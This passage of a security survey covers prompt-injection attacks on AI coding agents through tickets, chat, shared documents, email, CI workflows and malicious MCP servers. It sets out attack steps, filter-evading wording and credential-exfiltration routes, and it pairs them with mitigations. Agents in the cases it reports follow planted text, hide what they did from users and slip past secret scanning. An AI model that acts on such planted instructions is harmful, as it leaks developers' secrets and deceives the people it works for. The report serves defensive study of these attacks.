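3. A developer who has connected Cursor to Jira through MCP has the agent work on the ticket.
4. The planted text leads the agent to search the repository or the developer's files for a credential.
5. The agent sends what it has found to the attacker in the address of a web request.

The wording of the ticket mattered as much as the route. The attackers encoded the instruction as a string of characters and presented it as part of an error, so a person skimming the ticket would have seen the kind of garbled text that bug reports often contain. The decoded instruction gave the credential a harmless invented name, described what it looked like, and presented the search for it as part of the investigation, without mentioning passwords or keys. A filter for suspicious words would have found none, and a model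 trained to refuse requests for credentials was less likely to recognise this as one.

Zenity calls this a "0click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. The developer still has to set the agent to work on the ticket, but developers connect agents to trackers for that purpose. As with the GitHub demonstration, there is no reported success rate.

Unlike the Sentry attack, this one doesn't need the agent to run a downloaded program, so a rule against unfamiliar packages would not have helped. The secret was sent out in a web request, so a limit on which addresses the agent can contact would have stopped the attack. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists that limit first among its mandatory controls for coding agents.

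### Support desks and the databases behind them

Some ticket systems accept requests from outsiders. In Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk product, a company's customers submit requests and its staff answer them. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through this product, which it called "Living off AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* explains that an outsider submits a support ticket containing a planted instruction, and an AI system connected through Atlassian's MCP server later reads the ticket.

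PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry on this case in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, divides the test into eight steps, the last two of which are collecting data and moving it out. The entry describes a connection meant for help-desk work such as summarising tickets, so the test is only indirect evidence about coding agents. But an engineer who picks up bugs from the help desk may well connect a coding agent to the same server, and the agent would then read the same tickets.

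An attacker can also use a help desk to receive stolen data, because the person who filed a ticket can read the replies to it. An agent with permission to reply can send private information to the attacker inside Atlassian's own system, with no web request to an unfamiliar address. The limit on outgoing connections that would have stopped Zenity's attack would not prevent this. The company would instead have to keep internal data away from any agent that can answer outsiders, or have a person read each reply before it goes out.

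Support messages can reach an agent without a ticket system. SiliconANGLE lists database records among the places where Tenet's kind of attack can hide an instruction. Suppose a company's own support form stores messages in the same database as its customer accounts. A developer connects an agent to the database to investigate a slow query, and later asks it to summarise the week's support messages. The agent now reads strangers' text with a login that may open every table, although each customer can see only their own records. If the agent can also write to the table that holds the replies, an attacker could submit a message instructing it to copy private data into a reply, then read that reply on the support page. The same connection would serve as the source, the private store and the sink, though the developer would probably think of it only as database access.

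### Chat channels and shared documents

Fewer people can post in team chat. In Slack, for instance, employees, guests and members of partner companies who share a channel can post, and so can bots, which are programs that post automatically. If a bot announces new Sentry errors in a channel, anyone with the public key can get text into that channel, even if every human member is an employee.

A developer might ask an agent to catch up on a chat channel, or to find the thread in which a customer described a bug. Either way, the agent also reads messages from people the developer didn't have in mind. The demonstration by Zhao and colleagues began with such a message and ended with a changed terminal start-up file.

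The agent's own configuration is another target. The application typically keeps the command that starts a local MCP server in a configuration file. If the agent can edit that file, a planted message can get it to add an entry, and the application may then run the attacker's command as though the developer had installed a new tool. Even strict limits on what the agent itself can run may not prevent this. NVIDIA warns that MCP configurations, and the hooks that run at set points in an agent's work, often operate outside the sandbox that confines the agent's commands. It therefore recommends blocking the agent from writing to configuration files wherever they are, and from writing anywhere outside the project folder.

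More people can write the documents an agent reads than most users realise. Lakera's *Zero-Click Remote Code Execution* describes an attack on agents in code editors such as Cursor through a connection to Google Docs. An attacker silently shares a document with the victim, and the assistant processes it and carries out its instructions. This let the attacker steal credentials and keep access to the machine. The victim did not have to invite the attacker, because in a service like Google Docs the person sharing a document decides who receives it. The connection gives the agent access to everything others have shared with the user, who may assume that "my documents" means only documents they wrote.

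### Email

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it. The clearest evidence that email can be used to attack a coding agent is from Zenity, in a case where the message reached Cursor as a Jira ticket. The evidence about agents that read a mailbox directly comes from general assistants, not coding agents. The Next Web mentions a test in which researchers phished an AI email agent into leaking Amazon cloud keys.

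The result probably carries over to coding agents because the mechanism is the same. The damage would usually be greater, since a coding agent can run commands on a machine full of credentials, which an email assistant often can't. The mailbox adds to the danger because it holds sign-in codes and password-reset links for other services. An agent that can read mail could request a reset, open the message and pass on the link. But developers have less reason to connect a coding agent to a mailbox than to a ticket tracker. The relevant messages usually reach the tracker anyway, and connecting a mailbox brings in a lot of unrelated private correspondence.

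### Why internal channels carry outsiders' text

Most of these attacks work because a company controls who can log in to a system and assumes that this also controls who can write to it. But when one system passes text to another, people who can't log in to the second system can still get their words into it. In a typical case, where Zendesk is linked to Jira, a stranger sends an email, a program with a valid Jira account creates a ticket from it, and Jira shows the program as the author. This breaks none of Jira's access rules, because an authorised account created the ticket. But the fact that a stranger wrote the text, which is the one thing that would have warned the agent, may appear only in the body of the ticket, or not at all.

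People also copy outsiders' text by hand. A support worker pastes a customer's message into a ticket, and a developer copies an error from a log into a chat to ask whether anyone has seen it before. These transfers don't appear in any list of integrations, so disconnecting the automatic feeds reduces the amount of outsiders' text in an internal channel but doesn't remove all of it.

Hyrax suggests checking whether each connected service accepts unauthenticated writes from the public internet. That check would flag Sentry but miss a Jira project whose tickets come from a support mailbox, because only account holders can write to Jira directly. A better check is to trace the text back through every system that feeds the service to the people who typed it. For most trackers and many chat channels, some of those people will be customers or strangers. A channel whose text comes only from colleagues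 is safer, though an attacker who has taken over one employee's account can still write to it.

The table compares the channels on this basis. The measures in the last column would interrupt or at least hinder the attack described, but they don't stop the model from being fooled by the text.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Request that triggers the attack | What the agent can then do | What would interrupt it |
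|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry error reports | Anyone who copies the public key from the website | "Fix unresolved issues" | Run a program with the developer's permissions (shown by Tenet Security) | Approval for each command suggested by a tool result; no downloads of unfamiliar packages |
| Website logs at Cloudflare | Any visitor | Investigating the logs | Run code and send out cloud credentials; reroute email and web traffic if it can change settings (shown by Tenet Security) | Read-only access to logs; a limit on outgoing connections |
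| Jira tickets | Account holders, plus anyone who can email a linked support address | Working on a ticket | Send out secrets from the repository or local files (shown by Zenity Labs) | A limit on outgoing connections |
| Help-desk tickets | Any customer | Summarising or answering a ticket | Collect internal data and move it out (shown by Cato Networks, not specifically with a coding agent) | No internal data for an agent that can reply; a person checks replies |
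| Support messages in a database | Anyone who can use the support form | Summarising recent messages | Read other customers' records and write them where the sender can see them (reasoned from the permissions) | A login limited to the tables needed, without permission to write |
| Team chat | Employees, guests, partner companies and bots | Catching up on a channel | Change a file that the computer later runs (shown by Zhao and colleagues) | No writing to configuration files or outside the project folder |
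| Shared documents | Anyone who can share a document with the user | Work that draws on the user's documents | Steal credentials and keep access to the machine (shown by Lakera) | Access only to documents the user selects |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Reading or sorting the inbox | Leak cloud keys (shown with an email agent, not a coding agent) | No mailbox connection for an agent that can run commands |

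## What changes when the agent runs in a build pipeline?

An attacker who plants text in a ticket or an error report usually has to wait for a developer to ask an agent about it. In a build pipeline, submitting the text can start the agent. Many projects run an agent on every new issue to label it or draft a first reply, so a stranger who opens an issue decides when the agent runs and writes text that it reads.

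The agent also runs on a machine that is more valuable to an attacker. In GitHub Actions, a workflow file in the repository lists the events that start each job, and each job runs on a temporary machine called a runner. A job may receive secrets such as the model's API key, credentials for a cloud account, and tokens for publishing the project's packages. An attacker who steals a publishing token can send code to everyone who installs the software. GitHub also gives every job a token for acting on the repository, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, whose permissions the workflow's author can narrow.

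Nobody is there to answer approval prompts in a build pipeline, so the workflow's author has to decide in advance which tools the agent may use. What a hijacked agent can do then depends on how the runner is set up. *GitInject* (2026), which tests prompt injection in real pipelines, lists the sandbox around the agent's commands, the rules on outgoing connections, where the pipeline stores its credentials, and the permissions of the job's token as the relevant details. Tests with simulated tools reproduce none of these, so an attack that works in a simulation may fail in a real pipeline.

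### Which events expose secrets to outsiders

Someone without write access to a repository can propose a change by making a copy (a fork), editing it and opening a pull request from it. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from the tests that such a pull request starts, according to the press report *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. This rule is essential because the tests have to run the outsider's code, but it doesn't cover several other events that an outsider can trigger.

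| Event in the workflow file | What an outsider does | Are the project's secrets available to the job? |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | Opens a pull request from a fork | No, by default, and the job's token is read-only |
| `pull_request_target` | Opens a pull request from a fork | Yes |
| `issues` | Opens an issue | Yes |
| `issue_comment` | Comments on an issue or pull request | Yes |
| `schedule` | Nothing, because a timer starts the job | Yes |

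A secret is "available" if the workflow's author can pass it to the job, which doesn't mean that every job holds every secret. The `pull_request_target` event is meant for tasks such as labelling, which need permission to write to the project. It is reasonably safe if the job never runs anything from the fork, but that isn't enough if the job contains an agent, because an outsider can influence an agent with text alone.

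The default also withholds the key an agent needs for its model, because that key is a secret. Under `pull_request`, the agent therefore normally can't review an outsider's contribution. Maintainers who want AI reviews of such contributions have to expose at least that key.

Makers of pipeline agents add their own check on who can trigger the agent. Claude Code Action, Anthropic's packaged version of Claude Code for GitHub Actions, runs by default only if the person who triggered it has write access to the repository. OpenAI's Codex Action has the same rule. But most bug reports on a public project come from outsiders, so the rule makes a triage agent nearly useless, and both products have a setting that removes it. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman of the security company Aikido calls Anthropic's version of the setting extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger a workflow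 with this setting could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. Codex Action has a second protection, which a user would also have to misconfigure for such an attack to work.

Many maintainers had adopted the setting without much thought. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reports that Anthropic's own example workflow for issue triage used it, and that many repositories had inherited the problem from that example.

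### From a public comment to a leaked key

Aikido published PromptPwnd in late 2025. Its clearest case is Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. A workflow there passed each new issue's title and body to a Gemini model for sorting. The configuration listed only four commands, including one that edited issues. But the job also had a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to the repository.

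Daelman used a private copy of the repository with test credentials. He submitted an issue containing a complaint about a login button, followed by a block of text that looked like additional project instructions. The model followed those instructions and replaced the issue's text with the Gemini key and the GitHub token. On the real project, anyone could have read these credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of his report.

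The workflow passed the issue's text through environment variables, a standard precaution that prevents the shell from running a malicious title as a command. This doesn't protect against instructions aimed at the model, because the model receives the same text either way.

Aikido, which sells software that finds such workflows, says that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. The number is weak evidence of how many an outsider could have broken into, because some of the workflows Aikido found respond only to collaborators.

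In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan published similar attacks on products from three companies. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him develop them. He called the method "Comment and Control" because the instructions and the stolen credentials both travel through GitHub, and the attacker needs no server. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces his account.

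Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities, inserted the pull request's title into its prompt. Guan wrote a title instructing Claude to run commands. Claude ran them and posted a comment that presented an Anthropic key and a GitHub token as a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which few maintainers read. With Google's Gemini CLI Action, the planted text was in an issue's title and comments, and the agent published its own Gemini key in a comment.

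The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent required a maintainer to assign the agent an issue containing hidden instructions. Guan put them in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display in issues, so the maintainer would see only a harmless request. Copilot received the hidden text too and opened a pull request with a file containing four credentials. GitHub had filtered the agent's environment, scanned its changes for secrets and limited its outgoing connections, but the agent could still find unfiltered copies of the credentials, disguise them and commit them to GitHub itself.

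All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale and paid Guan $100. It said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and blocked the one command he had used to list the credentials. Google paid $1,337 and, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, added warnings to the model's standing instructions. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue. After Guan showed that Copilot's software was designed to prevent this kind of leak, GitHub reopened the report, paid $500, and described the cause as an architectural limitation it was working on.

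Even after these fixes, the model still reads strangers' text, can run commands and runs on a machine that holds secrets. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's product should still work in principle with different wording, though he hadn't tried a full bypass of the fix. He reports that the attacks succeeded but not how often. An outsider can use the pull-request attack only where maintainers have made secrets available to forks, but the attack through issues doesn't have this limit.

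### Cline: from an issue title to a package release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. In December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and answered new issues. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an outsider could use it to reach the tokens with which Cline publishes its software. Khan, who writes as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, set out this path:

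1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title looks like an error message and says that Claude has to install a helper package before continuing. The workflow puts the title straight into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs the package using its shell. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so the attacker's code starts before Claude has had a chance to inspect it.
3. The code replaces files in the project's cache, a store of downloaded components that jobs reuse to save time. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry, but the attacker can force old entries out by filling the cache with junk.
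4. At about 2 a.m. UTC a timer starts the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version. The job loads the altered files, which run and send out its publishing tokens.
5. The attacker publishes a release under Cline's name.

As Willison explains, the triage workflow stored the project's components under the same cache name as the nightly release workflow. An outsider could therefore use an issue to reach the release job, which outsiders couldn't start themselves. The triage workflow had little access of its own, with restricted permissions on its GitHub token and a key for Claude as its only secret. Separate tokens for nightly and production releases didn't protect Cline, because a nightly token could also publish a production release. The two marketplaces for its editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and both versions of the command-line tool were the same package on npm.

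Khan tested only the beginning of this path, using his own key in a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command on every attempt. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and his experience using the same cache technique on other projects. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without a useful answer, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow that day, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs, and began replacing its credentials.

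Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that the user hadn't asked for. The release stayed up for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of the editor extension.

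How the attacker got the token is less certain. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats it as settled that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan found. The investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that someone noticed Khan's test material before he published his findings, then copied the attack. Khan saw failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that matched traces left by his own public cache-poisoning tool, and on 10 February someone emailed him anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials. This evidence points to the triage workflow, but SafeDep says nobody has publicly confirmed the method. If the attacker used the workflow, the theft happened before 9 February, and the attacker needed only a token that Cline thought it had revoked to publish the release on 17 February.

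### Flaws in the software around the model

A maintainer can follow the vendor's advice and still be exposed to attack, because the program that runs the agent also decides whom and what to trust. In 2026, researchers found that several of these decisions were wrong.

| Product | What it wrongly treated as safe | Identifier | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Any account belonging to a GitHub App | None in the discoverer's account | 1.0.94 |
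| Claude Code Action | MCP settings from an outsider's pull request | CVE-2026-47751 | 1.0.74 |
| Gemini CLI | The project folder, and any shell command once the user had allowed one | CVE-2026-12537 | 0.39.1 |
| Claude Code | Every page on the Hugging Face website | CVE-2026-54316 | 2.1.163 |

GitHub Apps are automated accounts that programs use to work with repositories. Claude Code Action skipped its check for write access if an account's name had the ending that marks an app, on the assumption that an administrator had installed the app. But RyotaK points out that anyone can create an app and use it to open issues on any public repository. An attacker could therefore start workflows that were supposed to respond only to trusted people. The Hacker News (2026) reports that by default these workflows had read and write access to the project's code, issues and workflow files.

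Anthropic used such a workflow in the repository for Claude Code Action itself, so an attacker could have altered the code that other projects' pipelines run. Anthropic fixed the bypass four days after RyotaK reported it in January, but it needed several more rounds of fixes, lasting until April, to close related routes. It rated the severity of the problems at 7.8 and paid him $4,800 in all.

RyotaK also showed how an attacker could exploit permission to edit issues. An attacker who steals a token with that permission from a triage job can wait for a maintainer to write an issue that mentions Claude, then change its text before Claude reads it. Anthropic responded by making the software ignore issues and comments edited after the event that started the job. A later version, 1.0.185, had a related flaw. Sood explains in *Claude Code Action Bug* that when a label started the job, the software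 checked one person's permission but took the cut-off time for comments from a different event. Text added after a maintainer's authorisation could therefore reach the agent. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* says that Anthropic rated this flaw 7.5.

CVE-2026-47751 let an attacker run code in a project's workflow without having to fool the model. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, Claude Code Action loaded a pull request's files and started any MCP server named in the request's `.mcp.json` file, one of several kinds of project file that can start programs. As soon as a maintainer asked Claude to look at the pull request, the outsider's program ran with access to the workflow's secrets. The fixed version takes this file from the project's own branch. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action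 Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), which appears to describe the same flaw, gives the fixed version as 1.0.78, so that is the safer minimum. The flaw's severity score was only 5.3, even though it gave an outsider's code access to secrets.

Google's advisory on CVE-2026-12537, published in April as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), recommends that maintainers who process strangers' issues allow only a few safe commands. The flaw undermined this precaution in the mode that approves every tool call automatically. Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list in that mode, so a user who had allowed one harmless shell command had in effect allowed every shell command. In pipelines, it also trusted the settings in any project folder it was given, including an outsider's. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, and Corgea's *Gemini CLI* connects the advisory to the CVE number.

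Elad Meged of Novee Security, one of the two researchers credited in Google's advisory, presented his attacks on all three vendors at the Black Hat security conference in August. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single untrusted issue could compromise a workflow. One attack used Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records that this tool could open any address on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking permission. The site was on the approved list so that agents could read documentation, but an attacker could publish pages there and use public request counts to work out which ones the agent had requested, and from those reconstruct a secret. A list of approved websites is therefore a weak barrier if strangers can publish pages on one of them and see whether those pages have been requested.

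### Separating the job that reads from the job that writes

The easiest improvement is to give the agent a read-only `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which it can't use to change code or edit issues, whatever it reads. But a read-only token doesn't protect other secrets on the runner, and Cline's restricted token didn't stop the attacker's code from reaching the cache. The job that reads outsiders' text should also have no cloud credentials or publishing tokens, and no shell unless the task needs one.

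The key for the model is harder to remove. RyotaK considers it sensitive enough to make Claude Code Action unsuitable for untrusted text. A project can reduce the loss from a leak by giving the workflow its own key with a low spending limit. A safer option is to keep the key in a separate program that forwards the agent's requests to the model, so the agent has no copy to leak.

A job with so few permissions can't label an issue or open a pull request, so a separate job has to make the changes. GitHub's Agentic Workflows works this way. The agent runs with read-only access and lists proposed changes, and a second job with write permission makes those within limits set by the workflow's author. The second job runs fixed code and doesn't interpret the stranger's text.

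Splitting an agent's work into steps isn't enough to stop an attack if the steps share files. In a workflow that OpenAI used to find duplicate issues, one Codex run classified the issue and a later run applied the label with a GitHub token. Between the two runs, ordinary code checked the classification. According to notes on a talk by Elad Meged (Novee Security), planted text could get the first run to write an instruction file in the folder both runs shared. The classification itself was valid, so it passed the check, and the second run treated the file as its own instructions. OpenAI moved the work into separate jobs with separate copies of the repository and made the sandbox read-only.

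The second job can check a label against a fixed list, but a proposed code change is much harder to check. A program can confirm which files the change touches but can't determine whether the new code is malicious. Daelman advises treating the agent's output as untrusted code, which means that a person reviews it and that tests run it without access to secrets.

### One workflow, before and after

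The following workflow is a simplified version of Cline's. It starts when anyone opens an issue.

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

jobs:
  triage:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
        with:
          allowed_non_write_users: "*"
          claude_args: --allowedTools "Bash,Read,Write,Edit"
          prompt: "Triage this issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
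          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
```

The `allowed_non_write_users` line lets any GitHub user start the agent, and `Bash` lets the agent run any command. If the maintainers mainly want a label on each issue, they can replace the job with two smaller ones. In this version, `example/ask-model` is an invented name for a step that sends text to a model and returns its answer, without giving the model any tools.

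```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

permissions: {}

jobs:
  classify:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.ask.outputs.answer }}
    steps:
      - id: ask
        uses: example/ask-model@v1
        with:
          key: ${{ secrets.TRIAGE_ONLY_KEY }}
          question: "Answer with one word: bug, feature, docs or question."
          text: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}

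  apply:
    needs: classify
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    env:
      LABEL: ${{ needs.classify.outputs.label }}
      ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
      GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
      GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
    steps:
      - run: |
          case "$LABEL" in
            bug|feature|docs|question)
              gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
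            *)
              echo "Unexpected answer; no label added." ;;
          esac
```

A hostile title can still fool the model in the `classify` job. But the model can't install a package, so the attacker's code never runs and can't reach the cache. The model also never receives the key, because the step uses it to make the request and doesn't include it in the text. If the model returns anything other than the four permitted words, the `apply` job ignores it. The worst result is a wrong label, or a bill for many unwanted requests if someone opens issues in bulk.

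The maintainers might also want the model to read the code so that it labels issues more accurately. A file-reading tool could expose a secret on the runner, but the fixed list of labels would make theft slow. Each issue ends with one of four labels or none, which can reveal about 2.3 bits. A random 40-character token of letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker would need more than 100 issues to extract it. This holds only if the model's full answer stays out of the job's log, which anyone can read on a public project.

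Khan's advice for the release workflow still applies, because another job might later let an outsider run code. Jobs with publishing tokens shouldn't load anything from a shared cache. Nightly versions should have their own package name and publisher account, so that a stolen nightly token can't be used to publish to the package ordinary users install.

Unlike Cline's workflow, the new version doesn't reply to the person who reported the bug. The `classify` job could also draft a reply. The draft couldn't contain the key, but it could contain a link the attacker chose, which the project would post under its own name. A maintainer would have to read each draft before posting it, which would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

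## What can a malicious MCP server do?

In the attacks described so far, a legitimate service delivered a stranger's text to the agent. An attacker can reach the agent more directly by getting a developer to connect a malicious MCP server. The server's author writes the tool descriptions, which the model reads before calling any of the tools, and the server handles whatever data the agent sends it. A legitimate server with faulty code can also do harm by accident.

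A malicious local server's own code can normally read the developer's files and stored logins, so it may not need to fool the model. Fooling the model is useful when the server can't reach the data itself, because it runs remotely or in a sandbox, or because the data is behind another service's login.

### Instructions in a tool description

A tool's description normally tells the model when and how to use the tool, so it makes sense for the model to follow it. Tool poisoning exploits this by putting hostile instructions in the description. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that although the tool runs on the server, the attack works through the client, which passes the description to the model without checking it.

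A malicious MCP server can put instructions to the model in a tool's description. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer described this technique in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). They built a tool that added two numbers and also took a "sidenote" as input. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to fill the note with the user's MCP configuration file, which often contains credentials for other servers, and a private SSH key, which can be used to log in to other machines. They also instructed it not to mention this and to talk about arithmetic instead.

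The researchers connected the tool to Cursor and asked for a sum. The agent read both files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid the key even when expanded. In Willison's version, the tool forwards the stolen text to an outside address and then returns the correct sum.

A poisoned description can also contain instructions that apply only when certain text appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one with an instruction to forward the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The trigger could instead be text that looks like a password or an internal project name. Someone who tests the server with a few harmless requests may therefore see nothing wrong.

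### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days after the first notice, the same researchers published Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). They connected an agent to a trusted MCP server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a second server that they controlled as the attacker. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker's server offered one tool, which returned a random fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description and approved it.
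2. When the application started the server a second time, the server supplied a different description for the same tool. The new text told the model to change how it used WhatsApp's tool for sending messages. The application didn't tell the user that the description had changed.
3. The user asked the agent to send a WhatsApp message. The model replaced the recipient's number with the attacker's and added the chat history it had fetched earlier in the session.
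4. Cursor showed the call for approval. The message appeared to say only "Hi", because a long run of spaces had pushed the stolen text out of view. The recipient appeared as a bare phone number, which a user who relies on a contact list may not recognise as wrong.
5. Once the user approved the call, the trusted WhatsApp server sent the message.

Invariant Labs calls the switch in step 2 a "rug pull", and the interference with another server's tool "shadowing". The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, so a record of its calls would show only calls to WhatsApp. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have stopped the attack, because the server only had to supply a description. WhatsApp's encryption didn't stop it either, because the message went to the number the agent had given.

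In an earlier test with Cursor, the researchers used shadowing to redirect email. The agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user named someone else, and the changed recipient was visible only in the tool call's inputs. The same method could redirect a coding agent's GitHub comments or Slack messages. The attacker's server then only has to supply the malicious instructions, because the trusted services provide both the private data and a way to send it out.

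Rug pulls also make an attack hard to investigate. The server can change its tool descriptions for a few hours, or for one group of users, and then change them back. An investigator who connects later would see only the harmless text.

These were single demonstrations with software from April 2025, and no success rate was given. The WhatsApp theft depended on the agent having already fetched the chats. But the demonstrations show that approving a server once is not enough, and that a server with no access to private data can still be dangerous if the agent has access through another server.

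### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` stole email without using any hostile text. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. Its official MCP server was on GitHub, and Postmark says it had not published it on npm. A developer using the name "phanpak" copied the code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`.

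According to Koi Security, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of the server worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers described the server as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the publisher had put the extra line in the server's code. The server therefore added the address after the agent had made its call. Koi Security criticises AI assistants for sending such emails without question, but even a model that questioned every recipient would not have seen this address, and an approval prompt would not have shown it.

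The malicious version was available for only a short time. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says phanpak first uploaded the package on 15 September. If so, all the harmless versions appeared within about two days, and users had little time to develop the trust that Postmark says those versions built.

SC Media reports 1,500 downloads of the package a week, and Paubox reports a total of 1,643 before its removal. The total includes downloads of the harmless versions. It doesn't measure the number of victims, because automated systems download packages that nobody uses, and a single installation can send email for a whole company.

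Koi Security estimated from weekly downloads that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have been exposed. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* says the scope is unknown and may have been smaller. The stolen messages could have included password resets and invoices, so even a few could have given the publisher access to other accounts.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi Security made contact. That stopped new installations, but Expert Insights points out that existing ones remained compromised, so users had to remove the package themselves. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record, now identifies version 1.0.16 as malicious, so software that checks installed packages against such records can detect it.

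### Seven clients against four attacks

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested how seven MCP clients handled poisoned descriptions. They connected each client to a malicious server on their own machine and made an ordinary request, such as adding two numbers. One attack was meant to read private files, another to log the user's requests and tool calls, a third to show a link with a hidden destination, and a fourth to download and run a script.

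| Client and version | Model | Read files | Log activity | Misleading link | Run script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Default mix of models | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Langflow 1.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Partly | Partly | Blocked | Partly |
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Partly | Blocked | Blocked |
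| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partly | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partly | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Continue 1.2.10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Blocked | Partly | Blocked |

The share of attacks that fully succeeded ranged from 0% for five of the clients to 100% for Cursor. These percentages are based on only four attacks per client, so they are not estimates of how often an attack would work in normal use.

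Huang and colleagues conclude that the client matters more than the model. Their experiment can't establish this, because Cursor was also the only client running a default mix of models. Several of the other clients did well because the model refused to read a file or download a script.

Some individual results are also less informative than they look. Claude Code and Gemini CLI blocked the misleading link because they run in a terminal, where the researchers could not produce a clickable link. Cursor and Cline ran the script only after being explicitly told to, so it is hard to tell how much the poisoned description contributed.

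Five of the seven clients did not check descriptions for hostile instructions at all, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, made only partial checks. This finding depends least on the model. All of these versions are now about a year old, so the table is poor evidence of what the same products do today.

### Attacks that leave the task intact

A user may not notice an attack if the agent also completes the task correctly. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested tool descriptions that make an agent finish its work and then call one more tool, which supposedly keeps a log. The call sends the attacker the user's request, the name of the last server used, that server's response and the agent's answer.

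The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B on 555 tasks using five MCP servers, including those for GitHub and PayPal. They ran the tasks with and without the attack and averaged the results over five wordings of the planted text. In the 18 model-server pairs where the model could use the tools properly, the attack succeeded in 62.64% to 100% of runs. The logged information was 77% to 96% accurate.

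In 16 of those combinations, the share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points. GPT-5 was the exception, with a drop of 21.5 points on GitHub tasks and 18.4 on tasks using the map service Mapbox. The attack scored 0% on two other servers, one for controlling a web browser and one for market data, but only because GPT-5 failed to produce valid tool calls for them.

The wording of the description made a large difference. With GPT-4o on GitHub tasks, simply telling the model to call the logging tool worked at most 12.4% of the time. Specifying when to call it, giving an official-sounding reason and insisting that the step was compulsory raised the maximum to 66.8%. Two general-purpose injection attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time here, so testing a product only against those would have made it look much safer than it was.

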